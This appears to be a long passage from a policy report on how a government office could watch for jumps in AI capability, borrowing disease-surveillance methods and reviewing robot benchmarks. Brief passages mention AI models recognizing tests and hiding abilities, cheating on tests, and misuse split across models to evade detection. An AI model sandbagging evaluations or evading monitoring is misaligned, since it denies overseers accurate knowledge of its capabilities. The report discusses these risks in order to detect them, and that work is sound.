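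Use inside AI companies may give earlier warning of advancing domains than public use. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator of how AI will change work elsewhere, because the company has adopted AI so thoroughly. That is plausible for programming, sales and contracts, where they found rising output per person. Anthropic's experience is less useful for predicting changes in nursing or construction, which an AI company's staff don't do.

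### What the records leave out

Public usage statistics don't cover a model that a company uses only internally. They also miss open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run them. When people run these models on their own machines, no AI company receives the conversations. Criminals and firms with valuable secrets have the most reason to do this, so unrecorded use probably differs from recorded use.

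Misuse can also go unnoticed in a company's records. Tamkin and colleagues point out that someone can disguise the purpose of a request or split a harmful job among several models. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it isn't suited to finding a single extreme case, and it can't prove that a behavior is absent. It works better on large coordinated campaigns. For example, it exposed a network of accounts generating keywords for search-engine spam, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules.

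For such safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster sizes and can trace results to individual accounts. This lets it find small groups of users that its public statistics leave out.

Companies also choose what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages them from releasing usage data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) observes that a handful of labs hold the data and that their published analyses often address the labs' own questions. In a pilot, Anthropic let three outside research groups design their own studies and analyze the results independently, but Anthropic ran the data collection.

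A government office could ask companies for more usage data than they publish. The most useful additions would be total volumes for each product, which would let the office convert shares into amounts, and old data reclassified whenever a company changes its method. The office could also ask for a confidential list of small, fast-growing clusters, including requests the company blocked. Decompilation might have appeared on such a list when only a few hobbyists were doing it.

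## Methods borrowed from disease surveillance

Health agencies can't test a whole population every week, and the records that reach them are late and incomplete. They have developed ways to notice epidemics anyway, and some of these could help an office that can't test AI in every domain.

### Chosen clinics and early symptoms

Sentinel surveillance means collecting regular, detailed reports from a limited number of chosen sites. ILINet, the US network for influenza-like illness, has about 4,000 outpatient providers. According to the CDC guide *U.S. Influenza Surveillance*, they report each week how many patients had a fever of at least 100°F with a cough or sore throat. They also report how many patients they saw in total, because otherwise a busy week could look like an outbreak.

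CDC compares the share of visits for flu-like illness with a baseline. To set the baseline, it takes the average share in weeks with little flu over the past three seasons and adds two standard deviations, which gives 3.1% for the 2025–26 season. Baselines for the country's ten regions range from 2.0% to 4.5%, so CDC doesn't judge any region by the national figure. For the same reason, the office would need a separate baseline for each domain.

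Syndromic surveillance relies on signs that are less specific than confirmed diagnoses but arrive sooner. CDC's *National Syndromic Surveillance Program* (2023) describes tracking emergency patients' symptoms before anyone confirms a diagnosis. About 83% of US emergency departments send data, often within 24 hours. *The usefulness of school-based syndromic surveillance for detecting malaria epidemics* lists other possible signs, including drug sales, internet searches and school absences. ILINet is also partly syndromic, since its chosen sites count symptoms rather than confirmed flu cases.

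These early signs can save time. *Evaluation of natural language processing from emergency department computerized medical records* describes a Virginia system in which seven emergency departments faxed patients' complaints to the health department every day. The system showed the start of a flu epidemic before the sentinel network did. *Establishing and validating syndromic surveillance of gastrointestinal infections using routine emergency department data* found that German emergency departments were about a week ahead of laboratory reports. But the review *Effectiveness of early warning systems in the detection of infectious diseases outbreaks* includes systems that their evaluators considered an addition to ordinary surveillance, not a replacement. In one of these, in Westchester County, emergency staff brought several unusual events to light by telephone.

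The office could use groups of AI users as its sentinels. It might recruit 30 workplaces and hobby groups, and ask each one every month how many jobs it gave to AI and how many of those needed no correction. It could also choose sentinel tasks, such as decompiling one small program, and test every new model on them.

The nonspecific signs could include incident reports, falling prices for freelance work, or an unexplained rise in output per worker. If translation agencies suddenly doubled their output per employee, the cause might be better AI, a merger, or a change in accounting. To find out, the office would give the newest models a full translation test, which would serve as the diagnosis.

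### Choosing sites one at a time

Doctors join ILINet voluntarily, so their locations may leave large gaps. Polgreen, Chen and colleagues (2009), in *Optimizing influenza sentinel surveillance at the state level*, looked for better locations in Iowa. Their method first picks the site with the most people living within 20 miles, then repeatedly adds the site that covers the most people not yet covered. Computer scientists call this a greedy algorithm because it takes the largest immediate gain at each step.

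The first site covered 15% of Iowans, and the second raised that to 25%. Ten sites covered 56%, the same share as the state's 22 existing sites. Twenty-two well-chosen sites covered more than 75%.

The office could choose its sentinel workplaces in the same way, counting domains instead of people. In this invented example, it can monitor only three workplaces. Four domains occur at the consultancy, but three of them also occur at the software company.

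| Candidate | New domains, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | **5** | chosen | chosen |
| Consultancy | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Law firm | 3 | **3** | chosen |
| Hospital | 2 | 2 | **2** |

The algorithm picks the software company, the law firm and the hospital, which cover ten domains. The three workplaces with the longest lists would cover only nine. A greedy algorithm doesn't always find the best combination, but for coverage problems it always achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best coverage possible with the same number of sites.

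A surveillance site that covers a person won't necessarily detect that person's illness. Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues (2013), in *How many suffice?*, simulated detection using two million Iowa billing records from eight flu seasons. The state's 19 existing sites detected 24.2% of cases, while 19 sites chosen for coverage detected 28.5%, a much smaller improvement than the coverage figures suggest. Nineteen sites chosen at random detected 13.7% on average.

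Far fewer sites were needed to follow the timing of an epidemic. Case counts from two well-chosen sites had a correlation of 0.9 with the true counts over time. This resembles the earlier result that three domains show the general pace of AI progress almost as well as eight. But an office that wants to know which domain has jumped needs much broader coverage.

*Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks* (Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers, 2012) changed the algorithm's objective to predicting statewide hospital admissions for flu-like illness. For Texas, the algorithm repeatedly added the provider whose simulated reports most improved those predictions. The resulting networks predicted admissions better than networks built for coverage. Only two of the first ten locations were in major population centers. Flu rises and falls together in the big Texas cities, so a report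 from San Antonio already provides much of the information that reports from Austin and Dallas would. A second coding indicator might add little to the office's set for the same reason.

But the office can't copy this method yet, because it has no equivalent of the hospital records. It would first have to run full tests in all 20 of its domains for some time. *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation* presents a method for finding the US states whose reports would make flu forecasts least uncertain, but that method also needs data on past outbreaks.

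A short record also makes overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns for real ones, more likely. The Texas researchers had 222 weeks of data for one of their checks, and predictions for the following year stopped improving at around 100 providers. After two years of monthly tests, the office would have only 24 readings per domain. Choosing sites for coverage is safer until the office has a longer record.

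Sentinels also don't always report. Texas had 205 providers in the 2009–10 season, but Scarpino and colleagues report that only about half sent data most weeks. If the office's law firms stopped reporting while its software companies continued, the overall success rate could rise without any change in AI. CDC handles a similar problem in its state-level figures by adjusting the baseline every week to account for which sites reported.

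### When an increase becomes an alarm

A slow but steady rise may never produce one striking reading. Epidemiologists often use a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to catch such changes. *Epidemiology of pertussis in Alberta, Canada 2004–2015* gives this version:

C₀ = 0

Cₜ = max[0, Cₜ₋₁ + (yₜ − μₜ − k)]

Here yₜ is the current reading, μₜ is the expected reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum grows when readings exceed expectations by more than k, shrinks when they don't, and never falls below zero. The method raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold, h. The Alberta study used a k of 0.5 and an h of 3.

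Suppose the office uses the same values and measures each month's surprise in standard deviations.

| Month | Reading minus expected reading | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 3.6 (alarm) |

Every reading was less than two standard deviations above expectations. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus disease* includes a simpler rule that would have missed this change, because it signals only when a reading reaches three standard deviations above the recent average.

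According to *Surveillance of Community Outbreaks of Respiratory Tract Infections Based on House-Call Visits*, analysts usually set the allowance, k, halfway between the normal average and the average they want to detect. A k of 0.5 therefore suits a shift of one standard deviation. Raising the alarm threshold, h, reduces false alarms but slows detection. If readings are independent and normally distributed, an h of 3 gives a false alarm about every 118 months in one domain, or about every six months across 20 domains. Raising h to 4 would extend the 20-domain interval to about 17 months, but would also increase the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 6.4 months to 8.4. *Mobile Phone–based Infectious Disease Surveillance System, Sri Lanka* set k and h to allow one false alarm every 52 weeks in a system that tracked reports of animal illness.

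The office would have to adapt the rule because AI normally improves. If the time horizon in a domain has been doubling every four months, another doubling in the next four months is no surprise. The expected reading, μₜ, should follow the trend, and the office should calculate surprises from the logarithm of the horizon. It should also leave the newest models out of the trend, because otherwise the start of a jump would raise the expected reading and partly hide the rest of the jump. One of the methods in the Ross River study similarly leaves a two-day gap between its baseline and the day it checks.

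New models also come out irregularly, so the office should add one reading for each new leading model and compare it with the trend for the model's release date. If the office instead entered the same model's score every month until the next release, one lucky result could push the sum over the threshold by itself.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if the event it looks for is rare. Suppose each of the office's 20 domains has a 1% chance of a jump every month. The alarm has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of jumps. Its specificity is 98%, so it gives a false alarm in 2% of the months when a domain hasn't jumped. In an average month the office can then expect

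true alarms: 20 × 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.16

false alarms: 20 × 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.40

Only 29% of the alarms (0.16 ÷ 0.56) are real. If the office announced every alarm to its government, it would be wrong more than twice as often as right, and ministers would soon ignore the alarms.

A follow-up test helps a great deal. Suppose a full test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first alarm.

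| Method | True alarms a month | False alarms a month | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First alarm only | 0.16 | 0.40 | 29% |
| First alarm with 100% sensitivity | 0.20 | 0.40 | 34% |
| First alarm with 99% specificity | 0.16 | 0.20 | 45% |
| Full test of every domain, every month | 0.18 | 0.99 | 15% |
| First alarm, then a full test | 0.14 | 0.02 | 88% |

Halving the false alarms helps the office's credibility more than catching every jump. Testing all 20 domains in full every month would catch more jumps than the two-step method, but most of its alarms would be false, and it would take 240 full tests a year. The two-step method needs fewer than seven, which is at most about 13 weeks of work at the one to two weeks METR allows for an evaluation.

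The 88% figure assumes that the two steps fail for different reasons. If a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data, its score may set off a false alarm, and a follow-up with similar questions could wrongly confirm it. The office should write new tasks for the follow-up, or ask a sentinel workplace to try the model on real jobs.

How much to trust a first alarm also depends on how often jumps occur in that domain. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 68% of alarms are real in a domain with a 5% monthly chance of a jump, but only 7% in a domain with a 0.2% chance. An alarm about biological weapons may still deserve the first follow-up even if it is probably false, because missing a real jump there would be so harmful.

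### Google Flu Trends and the first COVID-19 tests

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu levels from Google searches. When Scarpino and colleagues let their algorithm choose between Google Flu Trends and Texas doctors as data sources, it selected Google Flu Trends first. Google's estimate alone predicted hospital admissions better than the state's actual 2008 network.

Their paper came out in April 2012. The following winter, Google Flu Trends estimated roughly twice as much flu-like illness as the CDC measured. Heavy news coverage probably led healthy people to search for flu symptoms, and changes to the search engine may also have contributed. Fairchild and colleagues warned in 2013 that Google Flu Trends' figures could "differ dramatically" from the CDC's. ContagionLive's *Improving Influenza Surveillance Systems to Help the Most Vulnerable At-Risk Patients* describes the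 service as deactivated.

People discovered the error because doctors were still sending in reports. Scarpino and colleagues had already concluded that search data could add to a network of doctors but not replace it. The office should treat usage statistics the same way. Even if they matched its full tests for two years, it should keep testing a few of the same domains directly so it can tell when the two stop matching.

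Early testing for COVID-19 failed in a different way. In the first weeks of 2020, CDC's rules largely limited tests to people with symptoms who had recently been in China or in close contact with a known case. In late February, doctors in California had to wait days for a test of a seriously ill patient who met neither condition and who became the first confirmed US case with no known source. A shortage of working test kits also held back testing, but the rules themselves made health officials unlikely to find cases with no known link to the outbreak, and the lack of such cases seemed to support the rules.

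The office could make the same mistake if it ran follow-up tests only when an alarm fitted an existing threat model, or only on models from the largest developers. It would find advances where it expected them and be reassured by finding none elsewhere. Its rotating checks of unwatched domains guard against this, provided that staff don't skip domains that seem quiet. These checks are also the only way to measure the alarm's sensitivity, because follow-up tests happen only after an alarm and so can't reveal the jumps it missed.

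Researchers in Seattle had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study. When they tested some for the new virus, they found an infected local teenager who hadn't recently traveled. The office can prepare for a similar discovery by saving models' complete answers as well as their scores, so that staff can later search the answers for abilities that no test was designed to measure.

### Incident reports as symptoms

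Several projects collect reports of harm involving AI, from fraud to crashes of self-driving cars. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology to interpret them. They point out that the number of reports combines three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

The number of reported harms can triple even though each use has become safer. This happens if use triples, harm per use halves, and journalists report twice as large a share of the harms (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3).

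A few unusual entries can also dominate a count. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They found two incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of the 2025 incidents were individual cases or safety tests, so nearly all of the increase probably came from three entries that each covered many users. One of those entries was based on a statement by OpenAI, so part of the increase may reflect what the company chose to disclose that year.

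In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports, with a better source, the collision reports that companies must file in California. They used a statistical procedure to sort each month of both series into phases, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, the measure used earlier for human graders, was therefore only 0.062, or almost no agreement beyond chance. Late reporting didn't explain the mismatch, since the correlation between the two series was only 0.2 even with the best time shift.

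Abraham and colleagues read the reports in the same database and identified Waymo's first incident, Cruise's arrival in California and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023 as turning points. They report in a conference abstract that this expert reading found shifts the statistics had missed. But the readers already knew how the industry had developed, so the exercise can't show that they would have noticed the shifts at the time.

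Correcting for use and publicity can also change when a problem seems to begin. Reports of deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of people) surged in 2023, but after Abraham and colleagues made these corrections, the increase appeared in March 2022. They estimated use from the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub, and publicity from Google searches. Both are rough estimates, and search data could mislead here as they did with flu.

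Required reports would be more complete, but Mengesha and colleagues found few such requirements as of May 2026. California's law, and New York's starting in 2027, apply to only a handful of developers. They cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and they don't require the reports to be published. A government office may still be able to obtain them, which would give it an advantage over outside researchers.

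All these methods estimate harm, but the office wants to know about capability. Harm can fall while capability rises, for example when developers add better safeguards. An advance that helps people may never produce an incident.

For the office's purpose, however, a single incident report can be enough. Suppose a court case reveals that an AI agent negotiated 300 supply contracts while posing as a person. That is strong evidence that at least one system can negotiate, an ability for which there are almost no benchmarks, though it doesn't show how common such conduct is. So staff should read each incident report and ask what the AI must have been able to do. If their tests haven't shown that ability, they should run a follow-up test.

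Mengesha and colleagues phrase every monitoring question as "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The letters stand for the subjects, their opportunity to experience the event, the risk event and the time period. The office can use this format for its sentinel workplaces, where it does need a rate, by replacing the risk event with a success, as in "Among contracts that law firms gave to AI, how many needed no correction per month?" Asking the same question each month makes the answers comparable. But the office should also record how long the contracts were, since firms may give AI harder work as it improves.

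### Where the comparison fails

Infections pass from person to person, so an outbreak in one city can serve as a warning for the next. An AI developer, however, can release a model in a hundred countries on the same day, so a sentinel in one country won't see it before a sentinel in another. Knowledge of how to use the model does spread between people, as when one hobbyist's report showed other programmers that a coding agent could decompile games. The most useful sentinels are therefore groups that try new models immediately and testers who have access before release.

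Flu also returns every winter and nearly disappears in between. CDC uses the quiet weeks to set its baseline, and researchers can compare networks over many seasons. AI has no quiet season, and it rarely loses an ability once acquired. The office will have only a few past jumps to tune its alarms on, and the next one may look different.

The most serious difference from disease surveillance is that an AI model, unlike a virus, may recognize a test and hold back. Under the earlier assumptions, if an alarm sounds and the full test finds nothing, there is a 4% chance that capability in the domain has really jumped. If models sometimes hide the ability, so that the test's sensitivity falls from 90% to 50%, that chance rises to about 18%.

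Success on a test is harder to fake than failure, although a model can cheat or may have seen the questions before. The office should therefore give success more weight. When a model fails a follow-up test but sentinel workplaces keep reporting that it does the same job well, staff should examine that work before they close the alarm.

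## Robots and physical tasks

Like persuasion, physical tasks are on the office's original list but not in its monitoring set. Testing them poses a separate problem, because each trial needs a machine, a set of objects and usually a person to put the objects back.

### Why there are so few tests

The office can test a new language model on its 500 programming problems just by sending the model text. A robot model, which researchers call a policy, turns camera images and an instruction into movements, so a real test needs a robot. Robots differ in their arms, grippers and cameras. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model called π0.5 separately for three kinds of two-armed robot. Its success rates on the three were 13.3%, 21.7% and 3.3%. Each robot had its own six tasks, so these figures can't show how much of the difference came from the hardware.

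Someone has to restore the scene before every trial. In RoboDojo, a person moves the objects until the live camera image matches a picture of the correct layout overlaid on it. Three people then score each trial without knowing which model controlled the robot. Each model gets only 10 trials per task. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes an earlier contest for robots that fetch things around the home. About 60 teams entered the simulated version, but the organizers briefly tested only three entries in a real apartment.

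Simulators reset themselves, but they reproduce friction, motor errors and camera noise imperfectly. Evidence on how much this matters is mixed. NVIDIA says the rankings on its simulated benchmark, RoboLab, correlate strongly with real-world rankings. *MESA* (2026) also found broadly the same rankings in simulation as on real robots, but only after training the models on simulated data. Models trained on real robots did so badly in the simulator that its rankings of them were unreliable. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of simulator, a model that predicts what a robot's camera would see. Its results for six robot models correlated at only 0.05 with their real performance. A version with extra training for towel folding reached 0.89 on that task.

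Companies also publish videos of their robots, but they choose which attempts to show. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time and its maker films 20 attempts, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.8²⁰) that at least one video shows a success. That video proves that the robot can do the task, but not how often it succeeds.

### What 50 trials can show

Suppose a robot picks up a cup in 35 of 50 trials. The 95% margin on its 70% success rate is

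1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 50) = 0.127

or about 13 points either way. To compare two robots with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials each one needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% false alarm rate, is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a robot with a 70% success rate from one with an 80% success rate takes about 290 trials per robot, or 580 in all. If each trial takes four minutes and resetting takes another four, comparing them on one task takes about 77 hours.

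Robotics researchers rarely run that many trials. Badithela and colleagues say 20 to 30 are typical. Even the real-robot half of RoboDojo, with 180 trials per model, can't clearly separate its top two models. They succeeded in 12.8% and 7.2% of trials, a gap of 5.6 points with a margin of error of about 6 points.

The office mainly wants to notice large advances, which is easier than ranking robots. Detecting a rise from 20% to 60% takes only about 20 trials of each model. The office could also stop early on comparisons that are already clear and spend the remaining trials on close ones. A method of this kind in *AnyRank* needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other methods with the same statistical guarantees.

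### The main tests in late 2026

In BEHAVIOR, a two-armed robot on wheels does chores in a simulated house. According to *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the 2025 edition had 50 tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog, and the average task took 6.6 minutes. Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit for unfinished tasks. The 2025 winner scored 0.260.

The 2026 edition has 100 tasks and a tighter time limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the second-place entry, which scored 0.615 and fully completed 41.2% of its attempts. The tasks changed, so the scores can't be compared exactly with 2025's, but a rise this large under a stricter time limit is probably mostly real progress. The test is also very repeatable, as the team's own three tests of its system averaged 0.613.

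Testing robots can be slow even in simulation. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) estimates that 1,000 BEHAVIOR episodes would take 1,275 hours if run one after another. Eight graphics processors and purpose-built software cut that to 18.1 hours. The paper's system scored 0.641 and completed 45.4% of attempts, but these results are from the public versions of the tasks, which developers can practice on.

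*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot models on real robots at seven universities, all using the same type of arm. An evaluator receives two models without knowing which they are, chooses a task, arranges the objects, and runs both models from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each a progress score from 0 to 100 and says which was better. The first round had seven models and 612 comparisons. Its rankings came closer to those from an exhaustive test, in which every model tried every task, than did rankings from the usual fixed set of tasks at one site.

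The simplest way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each robot model a strength θ:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

The rankings depend only on differences in strength between robot models, so they would stay the same if every model improved equally. To detect shared progress, the office would need to keep an old model in the comparison as a fixed point. The progress scores don't fully solve this, because evaluators choose the tasks, and the average score could stay flat if they choose harder ones as robots improve.

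The rankings are also less certain than they look. Badithela and colleagues found that 5,106 evaluations were still too few to separate the top five of seven models with 90% confidence. The leaderboard's own method still gives each model its own rank, and the model in second place changed between 2,450 and 5,106 evaluations. Some volunteers also left assigned evaluations unfinished, and RoboArena now marks models with few results. *RoboColosseum* (2026) adds that evaluators' freedom to choose tasks makes it hard to test a single factor, such as lighting, on its own.

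The OECD relies on expert judgment to rate robots. On its manipulation scale, example tasks are putting toy blocks in a container at level 2, setting a table at level 3, unloading a dishwasher at level 4, and helping a person dress at level 5. Its robotic intelligence scale rates how well a robot handles whole jobs, such as combining transport and cleaning in a hospital, which is level 3. The OECD put the best systems of November 2024 at level 2 on both scales. It found 11 benchmark tasks for the lower levels of manipulation, but none that covered levels 4 or 5 comprehensively.

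| | BEHAVIOR 2026 | RoboDojo | RoboArena | OECD scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 simulated chores | 42 simulated, 18 real | Evaluators choose | Examples at five levels |
| Scoring | Automatic, with partial credit | Automatic in simulation, three people for real trials | Progress and preference | Expert judgment |
| Systems | Published results from at least three | 30 simulated and 10 real in July | 7 at first, later at least 15 | Best available, as a group |
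| Repeatability | High | High in simulation, fairly high on real robots | Same start only within a pair | Depends on the panel |

The level descriptions don't include a minimum success rate. One panel could rate a robot that unloads a dishwasher correctly four times in ten as level 4, while another rates it lower. The office would have to set its own minimum before it could use these scales as an alarm.

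### A jump from outside the list

RoboDojo gives the clearest view of how fast physical capability moved in 2026. These are the best success rates on its simulated tasks.

| Results as of | System | Success |
|---|---|---|
| July 3 | Robot model, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.8% |
| August 4 | Robot model, G0.5 | 14.9% |
| September 10 | Robot model, DM0.5 | 19.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard conditions | 22.5% |
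| October | GPT-6 Astra, with demonstrations and up to ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

The August figure comes from *XPolicyLab* (2026). Part of the rise since July may be due to late measurement, because Chen and colleagues already mentioned G0.5 in their July paper but didn't test it.

GPT-6 Astra is a general language model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, showed it images from a robot's cameras and let it choose where to move the arms, although it had not been trained for these tasks. It beat all 40 robot models on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5, an older language model, had succeeded only 0.9% of the time under the same conditions. An office that followed only the leaderboard would have missed this result, because the leaderboard didn't include language models.

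The comparison wasn't entirely even, because the language models also received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. GPT-6 Astra's performance varied widely between tasks. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no robot model managed more than 0.7%. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack, while the best robot model succeeded 59% of the time.

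The jump to 81.9% in October came from the same model under different conditions. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) let the model study demonstrations beforehand and gave it up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, so with demonstrations alone it must have been around 27%. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) found that the model succeeded in 26% of 50 trials when it controlled the robot directly and 48% when it corrected the movements of a robot model. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) raised the model's success rate by changing how it communicates with the robot. The office should therefore test a new language model in several of these setups before concluding that it can't control a robot.

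Mistakes on real robots have worse consequences than the October result suggests. A simulated robot can drop a glass and carry on, but in the early hardware tests by Zhang and colleagues, unsafe actions damaged equipment. In the October study, GPT-6 Astra worked with eight robot configurations and was good at picking things up from a table, but it struggled with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Safety rules and mechanical limits also kept it from trying for as long as it could in simulation.

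### Why driving is easier to monitor

Driving has much better data. Since 2021, US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. California has long collected reports on test mileage and on how often a human driver had to take over. Researchers can track miles driven per failure over time, as METR did when it found that this figure doubled about every 20 months for Tesla's system.

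They can also compare crash rates with those of human drivers, because police and insurers already record ordinary crashes. A fair comparison has to match the roads and the weather, and allow for minor crashes that people never report but a company must.

Measuring the rate of rare events still takes many miles of driving. If a fleet drives M miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate is about 3 ÷ M. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. A thousand cars each driving 100 miles a day would take almost seven years to cover that distance. Injury crashes are far more common, so researchers can compare their rates much sooner.

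Several conditions made this possible. Cars operate on public roads, where governments can demand reports in return for permission. A mile is a natural unit of work, and most people would agree that a crash is a failure. Ordinary driving also provides the test trials, so nobody has to reset a scene between them. Warehouse and household robots lack most of these advantages, but hours of work could replace miles, and human interventions could replace driver takeovers. A government could ask for both figures when it licenses robots for public places.

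### Where physical capability could grow unseen

A company could improve its general robot models without ever submitting them to a public test. To appear on RoboDojo's verified leaderboard, a developer has to release the model and its code. This requirement makes the results easier to trust, but it gives a company with a valuable private model a strong reason not to submit it. The best public result may therefore be well below what the best existing model can do.

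Language models could also direct machines that are already in use. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent access to a robot's sensors and controls and let it practice. The agent wrote its own control programs without copying recorded movements or training a robot model. In simulation, it beat the previous best result on RoboDojo by 53.4 points. On two real robots, it learned tasks that included inserting pegs, using an air fryer and tidying up. The researchers say that connecting a new robot requires only a software interface.

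Laboratory equipment may be easier still for a language model to direct. GPT-6 Astra's main weakness is precise movement, but a pipetting machine already measures and moves liquids precisely. The model would only have to choose the steps and notice when something goes wrong. The tests in the table measure how well a robot handles objects, so they would not detect progress in directing laboratory equipment. The office would need a separate test, such as asking a model to run a harmless experiment on automated equipment and checking the result.

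There may be no public data on military and factory systems, because armed forces keep capabilities secret and manufacturers treat production figures as trade secrets. Factories also count finished and defective parts automatically, which gives a company a private score for training its systems. A government office can at least ask its own defense ministry for a classified briefing and its safety inspectors for accident reports.

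### How much warning slow hardware gives

One view is that the office can safely neglect robots because hardware spreads slowly. Someone has to build, buy and install each machine, and factories and shipments are hard to hide. Even if a company secretly developed an excellent robot model, it might take years to affect many jobs.

The opposing view is that better software could upgrade robots already installed. Suppose a country has 100,000 robot arms and adds 12,000 a year. A new ability that needs new hardware can reach at most 12,000 arms in the first year, while a software update that works on a tenth of the existing arms could reach 10,000 within days.

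RoboDojo supports this view in one important respect. Expert operators controlling the real robots by hand completed all 18 tasks in every trial. The arms could therefore already do the work, but the robot models could not control them well enough.

Many older industrial arms have no cameras or force sensors, and some work behind fences because they can't detect people. A software update can't add these sensors. Speed is another obstacle. In one trial, GPT-6 Astra completed 37% of the BEHAVIOR tasks, which are simulated chores, but needed more than 400 minutes per task on average, including preparation. People doing the same chores in the simulator took about six minutes.

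Robots take time to build and install, which probably gives good warning before they replace large numbers of workers. It gives much less warning of harms that need only a few machines, such as misuse of an automated laboratory. The warning is also shorter for cars, drones and other machines that regularly receive software updates. So before an advance makes the question urgent, the office should find out how many machines of each kind could accept an update.

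### Indicators the office could use

The costs and delays below are rough estimates, apart from the BEHAVIOR cost.

| Indicator | Cost | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published robot leaderboards | A few staff hours a month | Weeks to months | Leaves out private models |
| New language models on RoboDojo's simulated tasks | Model use and computing time | Days | Simulation may mislead |
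| New language models on BEHAVIOR, one attempt per task | About $7,000 | Days to weeks | Margin of about 9 points |
| Five real tasks, 20 trials each | A robot and two days of work per model | Weeks | Detects only large advances |
| Language models running automated lab equipment | Equipment time and a specialist | Weeks | Few tasks |
| Human interventions per 100 robot hours at chosen workplaces | Agreements and monthly reports | One to two months | Workplaces may give robots harder jobs |
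| Count of robots that can accept new software | A yearly survey | Up to a year | Shows potential, not ability |
| Classified defense briefing | Cleared staff | Up to a year | The office can't publish it |

The BEHAVIOR cost is the more than 70 million tokens (pieces of text or image) that GPT-6 Astra used per task, multiplied by the October study's rule of thumb of a dollar per million tokens. On RoboDojo, 10 attempts at each of the 42 tasks would give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points at a success rate of 22.5%, which is small enough to detect a jump like the one from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

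The office should start with RoboDojo, because it is fairly cheap and can test language models as well as robot models. A large rise in scores should trigger the 20-trial tests on a real robot. The staff should change the lighting, background and objects between trials, because otherwise a robot that succeeds only in a familiar scene could set off a false alarm. When RoboDojo made these changes in simulation, the score of July's leading model fell from 22.0 to 1.6 out of 100.
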